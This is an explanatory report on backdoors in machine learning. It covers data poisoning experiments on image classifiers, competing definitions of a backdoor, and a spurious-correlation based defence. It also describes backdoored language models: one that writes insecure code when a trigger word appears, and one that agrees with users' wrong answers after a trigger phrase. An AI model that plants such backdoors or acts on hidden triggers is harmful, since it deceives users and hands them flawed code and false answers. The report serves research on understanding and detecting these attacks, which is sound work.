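# Backdoors in machine learning models: what they are and how they differ from other failures of learning

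## What is a backdoor in a machine learning model?

A machine learning model has a backdoor if it behaves as its users expect on ordinary inputs but does something else when an input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is called the target behaviour. A standard example is an image classifier that recognises road signs well but classifies any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Most of the research literature is about backdoors that someone planted deliberately, usually by tampering with the model's training examples. Models also learn similar trigger-dependent behaviours that nobody planted, and researchers disagree about whether to call these backdoors.

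### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it, its weights. An image goes in, a list of probabilities comes out, one for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. No programmer writes down how to tell a frog from a truck. The developer collects images with known labels and runs a training algorithm, which adjusts the weights until the answers fit the labels. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_S$ with labels $z_1, \dots, z_S$, training looks for the weights

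$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the model with weights $\Theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so in practice the algorithm makes a long series of small corrections.

The formula contains only images and labels. It doesn't specify which part of an image should determine the label, so using any pattern that predicts the labels will lower the loss, whether that pattern is a wheel, a blue sky or a photographer's watermark. The developer then tests the model on images held back from training, which can reveal only the mistakes the model makes on those images.

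A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, dog and ship. Training uses 50,000 of them and testing the other 10,000. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that one standard network with ordinary training classifies 93.65% of the test images correctly.

### A red square on 500 images

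In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) added a small red square to a random 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 1%, and labeled all 500 as airplanes (class 0). About 50 of them already showed airplanes. The other roughly 450 showed other things, such as frogs, trucks and horses, and now had the wrong label. An attacker who did this would not need to do anything else to plant the backdoor, because the victim would plant it by training a model on these images.

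To see why, split the sum that training minimises into its clean and its poisoned part:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(F_\Theta(\tau(x_i)), \text{airplane}\big)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the image $x$ with the square pasted on. The square is the one thing the poisoned images have in common, so learning the rule "red square, therefore airplane" is a much easier way for the model to shrink the second sum than memorising several hundred images one at a time. The rule fits every poisoned image, and it doesn't increase the first sum because the clean images have no such square. Reducing one sum therefore hardly interferes with reducing the other, and training can do both.

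Wu and colleagues found that, for several kinds of trigger, the loss on poisoned images fell faster during training than the loss on clean ones. This fits the idea that a trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of an object such as a frog. Small patches in the corner of the image were an exception. The network did learn them, but more slowly, probably because training routinely crops and flips images, which disturbs the patch.

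Khaddaj and colleagues tested how the square's influence depends on the number of poisoned images. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset, so the number of poisoned images varied by chance from model to model. Models trained on more poisoned images favoured "airplane" more strongly when given a new image with the square. Their output on images without the square did not change with the number of poisoned images.

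In the usual terminology, the red square is the trigger and answering "airplane" is the target behaviour. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, is 1%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images on which the model shows the target behaviour. An attacker wants high clean accuracy so that nobody becomes suspicious, and a high attack success rate so that the trigger works.

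Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both be very high. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) poisoned CIFAR-10 at the same 1% rate and with the same target class, but used a checkerboard patch in the lower right corner instead of the red square. Their model had 94.52% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. Halving the number of poisoned images changed almost nothing (94.79% and 100%). A developer who tested either model on ordinary photographs would see about the same accuracy as from a model trained without poisoned images.

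The success rate is not always 100%, though. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), which studies how to choose which images to poison, uses a patch on a random 1% of images as its baseline. That baseline had an average success rate of 93.3% on one common network with the usual cropping and flipping, and 87.9% on another when the images were rotated during training instead. In Khaddaj and colleagues' main experiments, at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, one trigger succeeded 88% of the time and another only 50%. A poisoning rate therefore means little without the trigger and the training recipe.

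Test images that already belong to the target class can inflate a backdoor's measured success rate. If the target class is airplane, a clean model, one that nobody has tampered with, would still label most of the thousand airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set as airplanes, with or without a red square on them. Counting those images would give any trigger a success rate near 10%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way of cleaning poisoned training data, avoids this by measuring only on the 9,000 test images outside the target class.

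A trigger can also cause errors in a network that has no backdoor, simply by covering part of the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a yellow square on pictures of traffic signs, and the average accuracy of a network without a backdoor dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. A network that they had trained to misclassify signs with the square was right on 1.3% of such pictures. Without the clean network for comparison, one would attribute the backdoored network's whole drop in accuracy to the backdoor.

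An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels. In this "clean-label" attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Poisoning a tenth of the airplanes would again come to 1% of CIFAR-10, and someone checking the data for mislabelled images would find none. Clean-label attacks tend to be weaker as a result. In one version that Khaddaj and colleagues tried, the success rate was about 16% at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and about 59% at 5%.

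The model does not necessarily learn the exact pattern the attacker intended, so a somewhat different pattern can also trigger the behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a patch in one position and then tested them with the patch in other positions. A model trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner.

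Suppose someone slips a few hundred examples into the training data of a language model that helps people write code. In each example, the request contains a certain made-up word and the code in the answer has a security flaw. The trained model then writes sound code unless the request contains that word. The word is the trigger, the flawed code is the target behaviour, and the attack success rate is the share of requests containing the word that get flawed code.

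### Where the idea came from

The name comes from computer security, where a backdoor is code hidden in a program so that, for instance, a secret password gives its user more access than they should have. The program works normally for everyone else. Two groups applied the idea to neural networks in 2017, with rather different attackers in mind.

Gu and colleagues were thinking of outsourcing. Training a large network is expensive, so a user may pay a cloud provider to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it. The user checks the accuracy of what comes back on some held-out images and accepts it if the number is good enough. A dishonest trainer can pass that check and still deliver a backdoor, since the user's images do not contain the trigger. The team first showed this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They then moved on to American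 traffic signs, where stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower each made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a much weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model, cannot see the rest of the training data, and can add only a few examples, as a single dishonest employee on a data collection team might. The target was face recognition of the kind that opens office doors. With about 50 poisoned pictures added to a training set of roughly 600,000, the system mistook people wearing a pattern such as a pair of glasses for the attacker's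 chosen person more than 90% of the time.

### How a backdoor gets in

Most research is on backdoors inserted through the training data, as in the red square example. In these attacks, the attacker tampers only with that data.

An attacker who controls the training process has more options. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who gives a clean dataset to an outside platform, which then alters the data or the training schedule during training. Wu and colleagues add that such an attacker can adjust the trigger and the weights together, instead of fixing the trigger in advance.

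Finally, an attacker can change the finished weights directly. Gu and colleagues list this among the attacker's options, and they used a mild form of it to strengthen a backdoor they had already trained into a traffic sign network. They found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20. They then retrained the network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. After retraining, the boost lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker from 61.6% to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

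How a backdoor reaches a user determines what evidence is left to investigate. A user who trained on somebody else's dataset can still search it for the poisoned images. A user who downloaded a finished model may have only the weights, and one who pays for access over the internet may see only the model's answers. If the attacker edited the weights by hand, there may never have been any poisoned images.

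### Failures that resemble backdoors

Several other failures of learning can look much like a backdoor from the outside.

A **spurious correlation** is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. For example, nearly all the training photographs of cows might show grass. A model that uses the grass to recognise cows has learned a **shortcut**, and it may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

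An **adversarial example** is an input that someone alters after training to make the model get it wrong. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Gu and colleagues regard adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, but they note that a single change can sometimes make a model misclassify many different images, which is rather like a trigger.

**Memorisation of rare examples** happens when a model stores an unusual training example almost whole and reproduces its label or text when given a very similar input. An attacker can also exploit this. Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned samples for an attack based on one particular picture.

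**Overgeneralisation from narrow training** happens when a model learns a behaviour from a limited set of examples and then shows it in situations very unlike those examples. For instance, a language model fine-tuned on insecure code might start giving harmful advice on topics unrelated to code, perhaps only when the request looks a certain way.

Intent can't be determined from a model alone, which makes it hard to use for separating backdoors from other failures of learning. Khaddaj and colleagues mention an earlier finding about the original CIFAR-10 dataset, which has no red squares or changed labels. Adding deer antlers to a picture from another class makes a model trained on that data more likely to answer "deer". Nobody planted the antlers in the training data, yet a person who had only the finished model would see the same kind of behaviour as with the red square. The model behaves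 normally without the pattern and is more likely to predict one particular class with it.

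## How do researchers define a backdoor, and where do the definitions disagree?

Everyone who works on backdoors would call the red square one. Whether the deer antlers also count depends on which features of the red square example a definition treats as essential. Some definitions concern only how the model behaves, while others also require that someone put the behaviour there. A few, mostly from cryptography, concern a secret that lets its holder do something to the model that other people can't. This grouping is the report's own, and several definitions belong partly to more than one group.

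### Definitions based on behaviour

Khaddaj and colleagues set two conditions for a successful backdoor attack, and both concern performance. They write

$$\mathrm{Perf}(S \to S') = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{z \in S'} f(z; S)$$

for the average score on the examples in $S'$ of a model trained on the examples in $S$. The score $f(z;S)$ could be the probability that the model gives example $z$ the label attached to it. The attacker leaves most of the clean training set unchanged (call this part $S_C$) and turns the rest into poisoned examples $P$. The function $\tau$ adds the trigger to an image and, in this notation, also changes the label to the target class. The two conditions are

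$$\text{effectiveness:} \quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S')) \ \text{ is large}$$

$$\text{imperceptibility:} \quad \mathrm{Perf}(S_C \cup P \to S') \approx \mathrm{Perf}(S \to S')$$

The attack success rate must be high, and clean accuracy must be about the same as for a model trained on the original data. In the red square example, $P$ is the 500 altered images, $S_C$ is the other 49,500, and $S'$ can be any new images the attacker cares about.

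This set-up includes an attacker, but a model can meet the conditions even if the attacker does nothing. If the attacker changes no images, $P$ is empty and both sides of the imperceptibility condition are the same, so the only remaining test is whether the model responds to the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball", and they remark that most definitions would make this a backdoor attack.

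Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe a backdoor as a second task that the model performs alongside its main one. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of ordinary inputs and $\mathcal{X}^*$ the set of inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoored model $F^*$ then satisfies

$$F^*(x) = y \ \text{ for } x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}^*, \qquad F^*(x^*) = y^* \ \text{ for } x^* \in \mathcal{X}^*$$

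where $y$ is the correct answer and $y^*$ is the attacker's answer. A yes-or-no function $Bd(x)$ separates the two sets. It equals 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Both tasks have to use the same outputs. A model that counts the faces in a photograph, for example, can have the second task of recognising particular people, but it can only report whom it has recognised in the form of a number.

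The attacker's answer can vary from input to input here, which matters for language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user's suggestion if the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". If a prompt with that phrase asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Quito. Because there is no fixed target class, the attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts the user's wrong suggestion.

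The function $Bd(x)$ also allows triggers that nobody has to add to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, and planted what they call a semantic backdoor, which made the model label a review positive whenever a certain name appeared. The attacker doesn't need to change the reviews, because some already mention the name. Inputs with the trigger must be a small fraction of ordinary inputs, since the two tasks require different answers on them and the model can give only one.

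*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. The trigger must be a natural feature of the images, and the attacker may change labels but not images. The standard example is a training set in which green cars are labeled "frog". In one of the paper's experiments, the trigger was a blue background behind the digit 8, and the target label was 3. The network classified 98.2% of clean inputs correctly and classified 98.3% of the 8s on blue backgrounds as 3s.

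The most explicitly behavioural definition comes from Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They require four properties. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs (functionality). Adding the trigger must cause the intended misclassification (exploitability). One and the same trigger must work on most images of the class under attack (trigger uniformity). Finally, a person must still classify the image as before (human perception stability). With $F$ for the model, $g$ for the change that adds the trigger, $H$ for the judgement of a human, and $L$ for the loss, this comes to

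$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(F(x), y)\big] \le \epsilon_1$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \text{ from class } v}\big[L(F(g(x)), y_t)\big] \le \epsilon_2$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(H(g(x)), H(x))\big] \le \epsilon_3$$

The first line means that the model's average error on ordinary inputs is small. The second means that images from the victim class $v$ usually get the target label $y_t$ once they have the trigger, which covers both exploitability and uniformity. The third means that the trigger rarely changes what people think the image shows. Without this last condition, any good classifier would have a "backdoor", because pasting a large picture of an airplane over a frog would change its answer to airplane. People may notice the trigger as long as it doesn't change their answer. Nobody can write down $H$, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace it with a measure of how much the image has changed, such as the number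 of altered pixels for a patch.

They say their definition applies whether or not anyone planted the trigger. They compare backdoors with vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which can come from an attacker or a programmer's mistake. To show this, they took a clean image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and used an optimisation program to search for a patch. The patch it found covered 0.9% of the image and made the model classify 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the target class. The planted patch they show for comparison, in a different model, covered 4.6%.

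Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word even more broadly. They sent images to a finished classifier and, using only its outputs, ran an evolutionary search for image changes that made it useful for a different task. They got a digit classifier to recognise letters, and a commercial filter for "not safe for work" images to sort faces by demographic group. They write that they "activate" a backdoor instead of installing one. This is hard to fit even into a behavioural definition, because an important part of the second task takes place outside the model. The filter's outputs still mean "safe" or "not safe", and a separate program run by the attacker translates them into demographic groups.

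### Definitions based on history

In the early literature it went without saying that a backdoor is something an attacker creates. Chen and colleagues, who tricked a face recognition system with a pair of glasses, defined a backdoor adversary by three things: a target label $y^t$, a key $k$, and a function $\Sigma$ that turns the key into a set of inputs. In their case, $k$ is the glasses and $\Sigma(k)$ is the set of pictures of people wearing them. The adversary wants

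$$\Pr\big(F(x^b) = y^t\big) \ \text{ to be high, e.g. above 90\%, for } x^b \in \Sigma(k)$$

while the model stays accurate on everything else. Training doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The requirement that someone inserted the backdoor is only in the surrounding text, which describes an attacker who creates a backdoor in the system. Taken by itself, the formula also fits the patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean model.

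The survey by Li and colleagues defines some terms by how a model was trained. A "benign model" is one trained under benign conditions, and an "infected model" is one with a hidden backdoor. A trigger is the pattern that the attacker uses both to make the poisoned examples and to activate the backdoor later. Under that definition, a tennis ball that nobody used for poisoning isn't a trigger, even if it reliably changes the model's output.

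History also enters their formula. They describe attacks that work by poisoning as solutions to

$$\min_{t,\, w} \; R_s(D_t - D_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(D_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(D_s)$$

Here $D_t$ is the training set and $D_s$ is the part the attacker poisons. $R_s$ is the error rate on clean examples, $R_b$ is how often a triggered example fails to get the attacker's answer, and $R_p$ is how often a person or a program would spot a poisoned example. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights the attacker gives to success and stealth. In a simple patch attack like the red square, the trigger is fixed in advance and $\lambda_2 = 0$.

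The minimization is over both the trigger $t$ and the weights $w$, because the attacker influences how the model learns. Someone who searches a finished model for a patch can vary $t$ but not $w$. Li and colleagues use much the same contrast to separate backdoors from adversarial examples. A backdoor attacker who has interfered with training already knows the trigger, while an adversarial attacker has to query the finished model many times to find an input change that works.

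Recent work on language models often still counts a behaviour as a backdoor only if someone put it there. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a backdoor as "an implanted hidden behavior that is triggered by specific inputs". The trigger can be a topic, so that any request about the attacker's chosen subject sets off the behaviour. Such a request can look ordinary, so the requirement that the behaviour be implanted matters more than it did when triggers were coloured squares in images.

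The person who inserts a backdoor doesn't have to be an attacker. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used one to mark a model as its owner's property. A company that sells a model may worry that a customer will pass it on, and it needs a way to prove that a suspicious copy is its own. Their definition starts from a set of inputs $T$, the trigger set, and a function $T_L$ that assigns each of them a label which differs from the true one. A model $\hat{M}$ is backdoored if

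$$\Pr_{x \in \bar{D} \setminus T}\big[f(x) \ne \hat{M}(x)\big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \in T}\big[T_L(x) \ne \hat{M}(x)\big] \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ gives the true label and $\bar{D}$ is the set of inputs that have one. The model must be right almost everywhere outside the trigger set, and must almost always give the chosen labels inside it. Adi and colleagues describe backdooring as deliberately training a model to do this.

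To make the watermark, the researchers collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random class, such as "automobile". They then trained the model on these images together with the normal training data. The owner can publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels, which fixes them without revealing them. In a dispute, the owner reveals them and shows that the suspicious model gives those labels. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked model gave the assigned label for all 100 images, while a model without the watermark did so for 7%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on the ordinary test images was 93.81% with the watermark and 93.42% without it.

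### Definitions based on secret knowledge

Chen and colleagues noted that the key to a machine learning backdoor can be secret, like the password to a software backdoor, but their definition doesn't require secrecy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues made the key central to their definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

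Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and also produces a key $\mathsf{bk}$. The second, Activate, uses the key to alter an input $x$. There are two possible answers, written $+1$ and $-1$, and the algorithms must satisfy

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{Activate}(x; \mathsf{bk}) \rVert \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{h}\big(\mathrm{Activate}(x; \mathsf{bk})\big) = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

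The first condition limits the change to a small size $\gamma$, and the second requires the change to flip the answer. Both must hold for every input in a specified set. The change may differ between inputs, so it need not be a single pattern like the red square.

These two conditions don't guarantee that outsiders can't use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues treat that as a separate property called non-replicability, which holds if seeing altered inputs gives an outsider no real help in making new ones. One of their constructions lacks this property because Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain the key. The red square has the same weakness, since it stops being secret once somebody sees a picture with the square on it and notices what the model does.

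They define undetectability separately. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that honest training produces. The algorithm may have access only to the model's answers (the "black-box" version) or to all its weights (the "white-box" version). Whether such backdoors exist must be settled by proof. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor and calls the original definition of a neural network backdoor informal. Adi and colleagues had already defined the behaviour of a backdoored model mathematically in 2018, so the new part was the guarantee of undetectability.

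The key-based definition can count an honestly trained model as backdoored. Suppose honest training produces models so fragile that a quick search can find a small change to any input that flips the model's answer. A company could then train the model honestly and let Activate run that search. The result would meet both conditions, and it would be undetectable because the company did nothing unusual to the model. It would also be non-replicable, because outsiders can already run the search and gain nothing from seeing examples. The secret makes a difference only if the model would otherwise be hard to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues are aware of this. They define non-replicability by comparing outsiders who have seen altered inputs with outsiders who haven't, and they say the property is easiest to understand for training methods that leave no natural adversarial examples.

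### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of definition to five cases. "Secret knowledge" here means that the planter can use a key to change the model's answers and others can't easily do the same.

| Case | Behaviour | History | Secret knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square on 500 training images | Yes | Yes | Only until someone else sees the square |
| Ownership watermark | Only if a fixed list of images can be a trigger | Yes, unless the person who inserts it must be an attacker | No, since the key doesn't change answers on other inputs |
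| Patch found by a search on a clean model | Yes | No | No, since others with the model can search too |
| Green cars labelled "frog" | Yes, if a natural feature can be a trigger | Only if someone mislabelled them on purpose | No, since any green car will do |
| Habit learned from biased data | Yes, if the effect is strong enough | No | No |

Even the behavioural definitions disagree about the watermark. It fits the one from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, because $Bd(x)$ can check whether an input is one of the 100 abstract images. It doesn't fit the one from Tao and colleagues, which requires a change that works on most images of a class. If one of the abstract images replaced a photograph of a dog, a person would no longer see a dog. For the historical definitions, the question is whether the intent has to be hostile. Li and colleagues list the watermark under "backdoor attacks for positive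 purposes". In ordinary software security, *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposed that a mechanism must meet tests of intent, consent and access to be a backdoor. The watermark is intentional, and a customer may not have agreed to it, but it would probably fail the access test because it only gives the owner evidence.

Semantic backdoors, such as one triggered by green cars, are hard to fit to some definitions for a different reason. Tao and colleagues' definition requires a change that adds the trigger to an input, so to apply it we have to imagine repainting the cars in the photographs, which leaves them recognisable as cars. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition doesn't require this step. It is also less clear what it means for the model to behave normally on ordinary inputs, because a green car is an ordinary input. The model looks accurate only because green cars are rare in the test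 set, and a developer who tested several hundred of them would find the problem even without suspecting an attack. A key-based definition fits worst, because the driver of a green car can trigger the behaviour without knowing it exists.

Whether biased data can create a backdoor depends on how strong the effect has to be. Antlers make the answer "deer" more likely, but the effect is far weaker than the 90% that Chen and colleagues give as an example of a high success rate. Tao and colleagues leave their thresholds open, and if the thresholds are low enough, almost any feature that a classifier uses could count as a trigger. The tennis ball raises a further problem because a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball in front of it shows two things, and the classifier has to name one. If the ball is large, "tennis ball" is arguably a correct answer.

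Comparing the red square with the patch found on a clean model shows the main disagreement. In both cases, a small addition to the image makes the model assign most images to one class, and the model is otherwise accurate. The cases differ in what happened to the model before anyone tested it.

### Why the model's behaviour can't settle intent

If a backdoor has to be planted on purpose, a test that examines only the model cannot always tell whether it has one. Suppose an attacker relabels every green car in a training set as a frog, and at another company an annotator who misread the instructions makes the same changes to another copy of the data. If both companies run the same training program with the same random numbers, they end up with identical weights. Only the first model has a backdoor under this definition, but the test must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one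 of them.

The example is contrived, but it shows that intent isn't a property of the function a model computes. Behaviour can still be evidence of intent. It is hard to think of an accident that would put identical red squares on hundreds of images of frogs, trucks and horses and label them all as airplanes. But this is an argument about how the model probably came to behave this way, and it requires some idea of how often ordinary training produces something similar.

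In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) faced the same difficulty with conventional software. They define a backdoor as an intentional construct, known to whoever implemented it and unknown to the user, that compromises the security the user expects. To make this precise, they compare several descriptions of one system: what the developer meant to build, what the system actually does, and what the user believes it does. A backdoor appears, at least in part, in the developer's description and in the actual system, but not in the user's description. An ordinary bug is in the actual system but not in the developer's description.

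An analyst can find out what a program does by taking it apart. Thomas and Francillon say that to call something in it a backdoor, the analyst must also show that it was part of the developer's version, for instance from the log of source code changes or by comparing successive releases. Where such records don't exist, the way the mechanism is built may suggest intent. Thomas and Francillon leave many questions of intent aside as social or political.

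Machine learning adds a complication, because the developer and the person who planted the backdoor may be strangers. A company that trains on poisoned data from the internet unknowingly builds the backdoor into its own model. Thomas and Francillon mention a similar case, in which device makers ship other companies' software that contains backdoors. When the training data was poisoned, asking what the developer intended would give the wrong answer, so one would have to find out where the poisoned examples came from.

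### What each kind of definition is good for

People who use a model have good reason to prefer a behavioural definition. If a small patch can get a bad loan application approved, the bank loses the same money whether an attacker planted the weakness or training produced it by accident. Users can also test for a backdoor in this sense without knowing anything about the people who made the model. But the definition is very broad. Tao and colleagues found at least one such trigger in every clean model they examined, so a buyer may not learn much from being told that a model has a backdoor.

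Someone investigating an incident needs to know how the model acquired the behavior. If an attacker poisoned the data, somebody is responsible, and other models trained on the same data may be compromised. If an annotator misread the instructions, the remedy is to correct the labels and train again. Calling both cases "backdoors" would hide the difference that the investigator is trying to establish. But the records needed to tell them apart may be missing, and someone who downloads a model may never be able to say whether the word applies.

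A security analyst wants to know who can exploit the weakness and how difficult that would be. Many people could use an adversarial patch that anyone can find with the weights and some computing time. A backdoor that only one company can use leaves that company as the only possible attacker, but ordinary testing is much less likely to reveal it. The set of possible attackers can also change while the model stays the same, for example when somebody posts a picture of the trigger online.

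Researchers can keep most of these advantages by defining a backdoor by its behaviour and using an adjective for its history. A planted backdoor is then one that somebody put in on purpose, and a natural backdoor is one that works on a model nobody tampered with. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which looks for natural backdoors in language models for program code, makes this distinction with the terms "natural" and "injected". It treats the effects of the two kinds as similar but says they differ in origin, in how the model learns them, in what the triggers mean, and in how they relate to the data distribution. If that is right, the two kinds might leave different traces, and an investigator could look for those as well as for the attacker's intent.

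## Is a backdoor just a spurious correlation that someone planted?

Neither the red square nor the grass behind the cows has anything to do with the task, but each predicts the label in the training data, so a model can learn to rely on it. Several groups of researchers have concluded that a planted trigger is simply a spurious correlation. This is largely right about what happens during training, but it is less useful for removing backdoors, because many remedies for spurious correlations need training examples that break the correlation, and the training data usually contains none for a planted trigger.

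### The formal link

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses the example of a classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds. Some features of a photograph, such as wing colour, are relevant to this task, and others, such as the background, are not. The paper calls any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label spurious. Some of these correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others arise only because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world, as when all the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs don't.

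Such distortions are usually accidental, but Steinmann and colleagues also list deliberate ones, including data poisoning and ownership watermarks. In their notation, a poisoner adds a new feature $f_{\text{adv}}$, the trigger, to the input features. This creates a correlation $c(f_{\text{adv}}, f_{\text{target}})$ with the label that is absent from the undistorted data. On this account, the only difference between the red square and the photographer's signature is that someone intended the red square to have this effect.

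Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, make the same link with probabilities. Let $Y$ be the label, $y_t$ the target class, and $Z$ the trigger in an example, with $Z = 0$ if there is none. In the poisoned data,

$$P(Y = y_t \mid Z \neq 0) = 1$$

whereas in the real world the trigger has no effect on the correct label. A feature whose relation to the label changes between training and use is what Liu and colleagues mean by a spurious feature, so they conclude that the trigger is one.

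The match is not quite exact, though, because their definition also requires the relevant features to keep the same relation to the label everywhere. This holds for a clean-label attack. In the red square example, however, about 50 of the 5,000 frogs are labeled "airplane", so looking like a frog predicts the label "frog" only 99% of the time.

One percent is a small discrepancy, but it affects what the model has to learn. A cow on grass has the correct label, so a model could fit all the cow pictures by learning what cows look like, without using the grass. To fit a frog labelled "airplane", it has to use the square or memorise the picture. Changing labels therefore pushes the model towards the trigger harder than an ordinary spurious correlation would, which is probably one reason clean-label attacks tend to be weaker.

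The definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits triggers less well, because it requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one class, as a water background occurs with both kinds of bird. The red square occurs only with "airplane", so it doesn't strictly qualify. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, which seems right. But the condition has a practical purpose. If some landbirds stand in front of water, a training method can use those pictures to teach the model that a bird in front of water isn't always a waterbird.

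### Finding triggers by counting words

If triggers are spurious correlations, methods for finding spurious correlations should also find triggers. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, tested this on text classifiers. They took a score from earlier work on accidental biases in language datasets and computed it for every word in the training data:

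$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts that contain the word $a$, $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the share of those texts with the label $y$, and $p(y)$ is the share of all texts with that label. The numerator is the difference between these two shares. The denominator is the typical size of that difference if the word were unrelated to the label.

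Take an invented set of film reviews, half of them positive. An attacker has put a made-up word into 100 reviews and labelled all of them positive. The word's score is

$$z = \frac{1 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/100}} = \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 10$$

The word "excellent" appears in 400 of the reviews, and 90% of those are positive:

$$z = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/400}} = \frac{0.4}{0.025} = 16$$

"Excellent" scores higher than the trigger, although it is a word that a model judging reviews should use. If a popular film's title appeared in 100 reviews, all positive, it would score 10, the same as the planted word. The score measures only how strongly a word and a label go together, not whether the word is relevant or how the association came about.

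He and colleagues could still use it because their triggers were extreme. They poisoned 20% of the training examples in four datasets and fine-tuned BERT, a very small language model by current standards. One attack inserted rare meaningless words such as "cf" and "mb", another inserted a whole sentence, and a third paraphrased each text into an unusual sentence structure. The defence discarded every training text containing a word whose score was about 18 standard deviations or more from the average for all words.

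This removed all the texts with planted rare words from all four datasets, along with at most 3.6% of the clean texts. It also removed all the texts with a planted sentence, but in the film review dataset it removed 24.6% of the clean texts too, probably because the planted sentence there was "I watched this movie" and many clean reviews contain those words.

The sentence structure attack was harder to stop. For their main results, He and colleagues combined the word scores with similar scores for grammatical patterns. On a dataset of news articles, this removed more than 92% of the poisoned texts, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the remaining poisoned texts, about 2% of the training data, were enough to plant the backdoor. Against the rare words, the combined filter reduced the success rate to about the level of a model trained on clean data. Overall, it kept only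 about 65% of the training examples, when a perfect filter would have kept 80%, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell only slightly.

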